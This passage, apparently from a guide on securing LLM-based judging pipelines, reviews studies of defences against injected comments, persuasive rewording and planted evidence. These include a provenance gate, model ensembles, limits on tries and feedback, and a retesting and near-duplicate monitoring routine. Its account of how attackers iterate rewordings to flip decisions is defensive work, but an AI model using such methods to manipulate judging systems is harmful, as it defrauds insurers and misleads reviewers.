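Li and colleagues used models that score translations to test a version of the defence without the special training. It lowered the attack success rate by 6.5 percentage points, to about 60 percent, and preserved 84 percent of the models' normal scoring behaviour by the study's measure. Three simpler defences, which added markers, a warning or a repeat of the task, preserved over 92 percent but didn't lower the attack success rate.

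Even perfect separation of instructions from data would not stop a flawed argument, because an argument contains no instruction and is part of the data the judging model has to evaluate. An owner therefore has reason to try separation if the pipeline failed mainly against injected commands, but not if arguments caused the failures.

### Deciding without the outsider's comments

Wang and colleagues propose the Provenance Gate, a defence that considers only who wrote a comment and ignores what it contains. It divides a case into the main record, later entries from trusted sources, and comments from anyone else. It returns the decision the model reaches on the record and trusted entries alone. If the comments would have changed that decision, the gate blocks the change and reports it.

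In the earlier example of a power cut ten minutes short of the policy's four-hour minimum, a claims handler could change the decision by adding a corrected meter reading of five hours, but an outsider could not change it by arguing that four hours is only approximate.

Trusted entries can still cause errors by reinterpreting the rule, so the software also prompts the model to check for this. The software sends such cases to a person, along with cases where the model's answer is exactly between two options.

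The gate stopped all 75 successful attacks on Jev and all 225 on five other models. No defence based on extra prompt wording stopped more than 52 percent of the attacks on any of those five. Wang and colleagues did not run an adaptive attack on the gate, because they have a proof that no comment can affect its output. The proof is simple, since the model never reads the comments when it makes the decision that counts. The proof assumes that every entry has the right label and that the model gives the same answer to the same input, which is only approximately true of Jev.

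When no trusted source has added anything, the gate gives the same decision as a pipeline that deletes all outside comments. Unlike that pipeline, it also reports attempted changes and can accept trusted updates. It accepted all the genuine updates in a small test on Jev, but wrongly held or referred 45.5 percent of them on the smallest model. It also blocks comments that point out a real mistake until a trusted reviewer enters the correction.

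The gate can't protect a résumé screener from the résumé, because the résumé is the main record and the screener would have nothing to judge without it. The same is true of a claim submitted to a fact-checker. A fact-checker could apply a version of the gate to its evidence by checking whether the verdict stays the same without documents from websites where anyone can publish. That version would need its own test, since some true reports appear only on such sites.

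### Using several different models

Orenstein and Birman, in *Breaking and Defending LLM-Powered Social Media Bot Detection Systems*, combined several small open models to decide whether an account belonged to a bot. Some models vote on whether the text looks manipulated, and if they decide it does, the software adds defensive instructions before the final classification. The researchers report that two models used separately averaged 90.0 percent accuracy before the attacks and 72.5 percent under attack. The combined system reached 86.2 percent under attack and wrongly flagged 13 percent of human accounts, about the same share as the separate models before the attack.

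The starting figure of 90 percent is doubtful. Half the accounts were bots, and the models caught 80.3 percent of the bots and wrongly flagged 12.9 percent of the humans, which implies an accuracy of about 84 percent. If those two rates are right, the attacks did less damage than reported, and the combined system did slightly better under attack than the separate models did when not under attack.

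A fairer comparison is with the best single model and defence, which reached about 82 percent, so combining models added about four points. But Orenstein and Birman chose the members of the combined system for their performance across the same types of attack, and they report no attack designed against the combination. Models often share errors, so an adaptive attacker might find text that fools most of them at once.

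### Fewer tries and less feedback

Most of the successes in the attack by Bethany and colleagues came within four tries, so on Verifact a limit of four tries instead of ten would reduce the attack success rate from 40 percent to between 24 and 30 percent. A limit of one would help more, but honest customers sometimes need to correct a date or add a missing invoice. A limit doesn't affect someone who perfects the text on another system and submits it once.

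Giving attackers less informative feedback also slows them down. Hiding explanations helped in the planted-evidence experiments, mainly against attackers who could plant only a few documents. But in Nasr and colleagues' contest, people broke defences even with limited information and feedback, so an owner shouldn't rely on secrecy alone.

Withholding the reasons for a decision also harms honest applicants. Someone who is told only "refused" doesn't know whether to correct a mistake, appeal or give up, and wrong decisions become harder to discover. The owner also has to check whether the law requires giving reasons.

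Some reasons for a decision help honest people much more than attackers. If the reason is "Your policy covers power cuts of at least four hours, and our records show three hours and fifty minutes", a customer knows what to dispute, but an attacker can't lengthen the power cut by rewording the claim. If the reason is "Your application scored 69 and needed 70", an honest applicant gets little guidance, and an attacker can see how close the last version came. A reasonable compromise is to state the rule and the deciding fact, withhold the model's score, and let a person handle appeals.

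### A routine for retesting

The tester can run the cheapest checks first, so that a bad defence fails before anyone pays for the expensive ones.

| Step | What the tester runs | Reason to reject the defence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Clean accuracy | Unaltered cases with known answers, including clumsy and hedged honest ones | More honest people get wrong decisions than the limit allows |
| 2. Old attacks | Every saved success, with and without the defence | Too many still work |
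| 3. Adaptive attacks | New searches against the defended pipeline, with the expected attacker's tries and feedback | The success rate exceeds the limit |
| 4. Review load | Ordinary and attacked cases through the full queue | Staff can't review the referred cases properly |

If old attacks still work in step 2, the owner can reject the defence at once. If they all fail, the tester still needs step 3 to find out whether the defence works.

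At least one attacker in step 3 should know how the defence works. Some of the testing should be done by hand. Nasr and colleagues advise the people who build a defence to try to break it themselves, because they know it best. The tester should reserve some cases for the final adaptive attack. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* compares this attack to evaluating a model on its test data, so an owner who adjusts the defence afterwards needs a new attack and preferably new cases.

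The owner should repeat all four steps after any change to a model, a prompt or the search provider. A defence chosen for one model may work poorly on its replacement. In Wang and colleagues' tests, putting markers between the words of a comment was the best prompt defence on three of the five other models and the worst on another, where it stopped only 8 of 43 attacks. A new search provider can change how rewording a claim affects the search results and how easily planted pages appear in them.

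Suppliers sometimes update hosted models or search indexes without telling customers. To detect this, the owner can submit the same 200 cases every week and count the decisions that change. If about 2 percent normally change by chance, four changes are expected, but twelve would be a good reason to run the full routine early.

### Watching for near-duplicates

Between tests, the owner can look for people who keep submitting versions of the same text. An attacker who rewords a claim has to keep its meaning, so the versions tend to resemble each other. Embedding similarity can find pairs worth comparing, though it is too crude to prove that two claims mean the same thing. The search should cover all accounts, because an attacker may have several.

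If a pipeline rejects several versions of a claim and then accepts a very similar one, the change of decision is a more useful sign of an attack than similarity alone. The software can hold that acceptance until a person has compared the versions. Similarity alone is weak evidence because thousands of people may repeat the same rumour, and customers resubmit claims to correct mistakes.

Suppose an insurer receives 10,000 claims a month. Of these, 300 closely resemble an earlier refused claim, and the pipeline would now approve 20 of the 300. Holding all 300 for review would delay many honest customers, while holding only the 20 adds less than one review a day. The reviewer should see what changed between versions, because a new invoice may justify payment but new wording about the same facts usually doesn't. If the wording alone changed the decision, the tester can add that claim to the saved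 attacks for the next retest.
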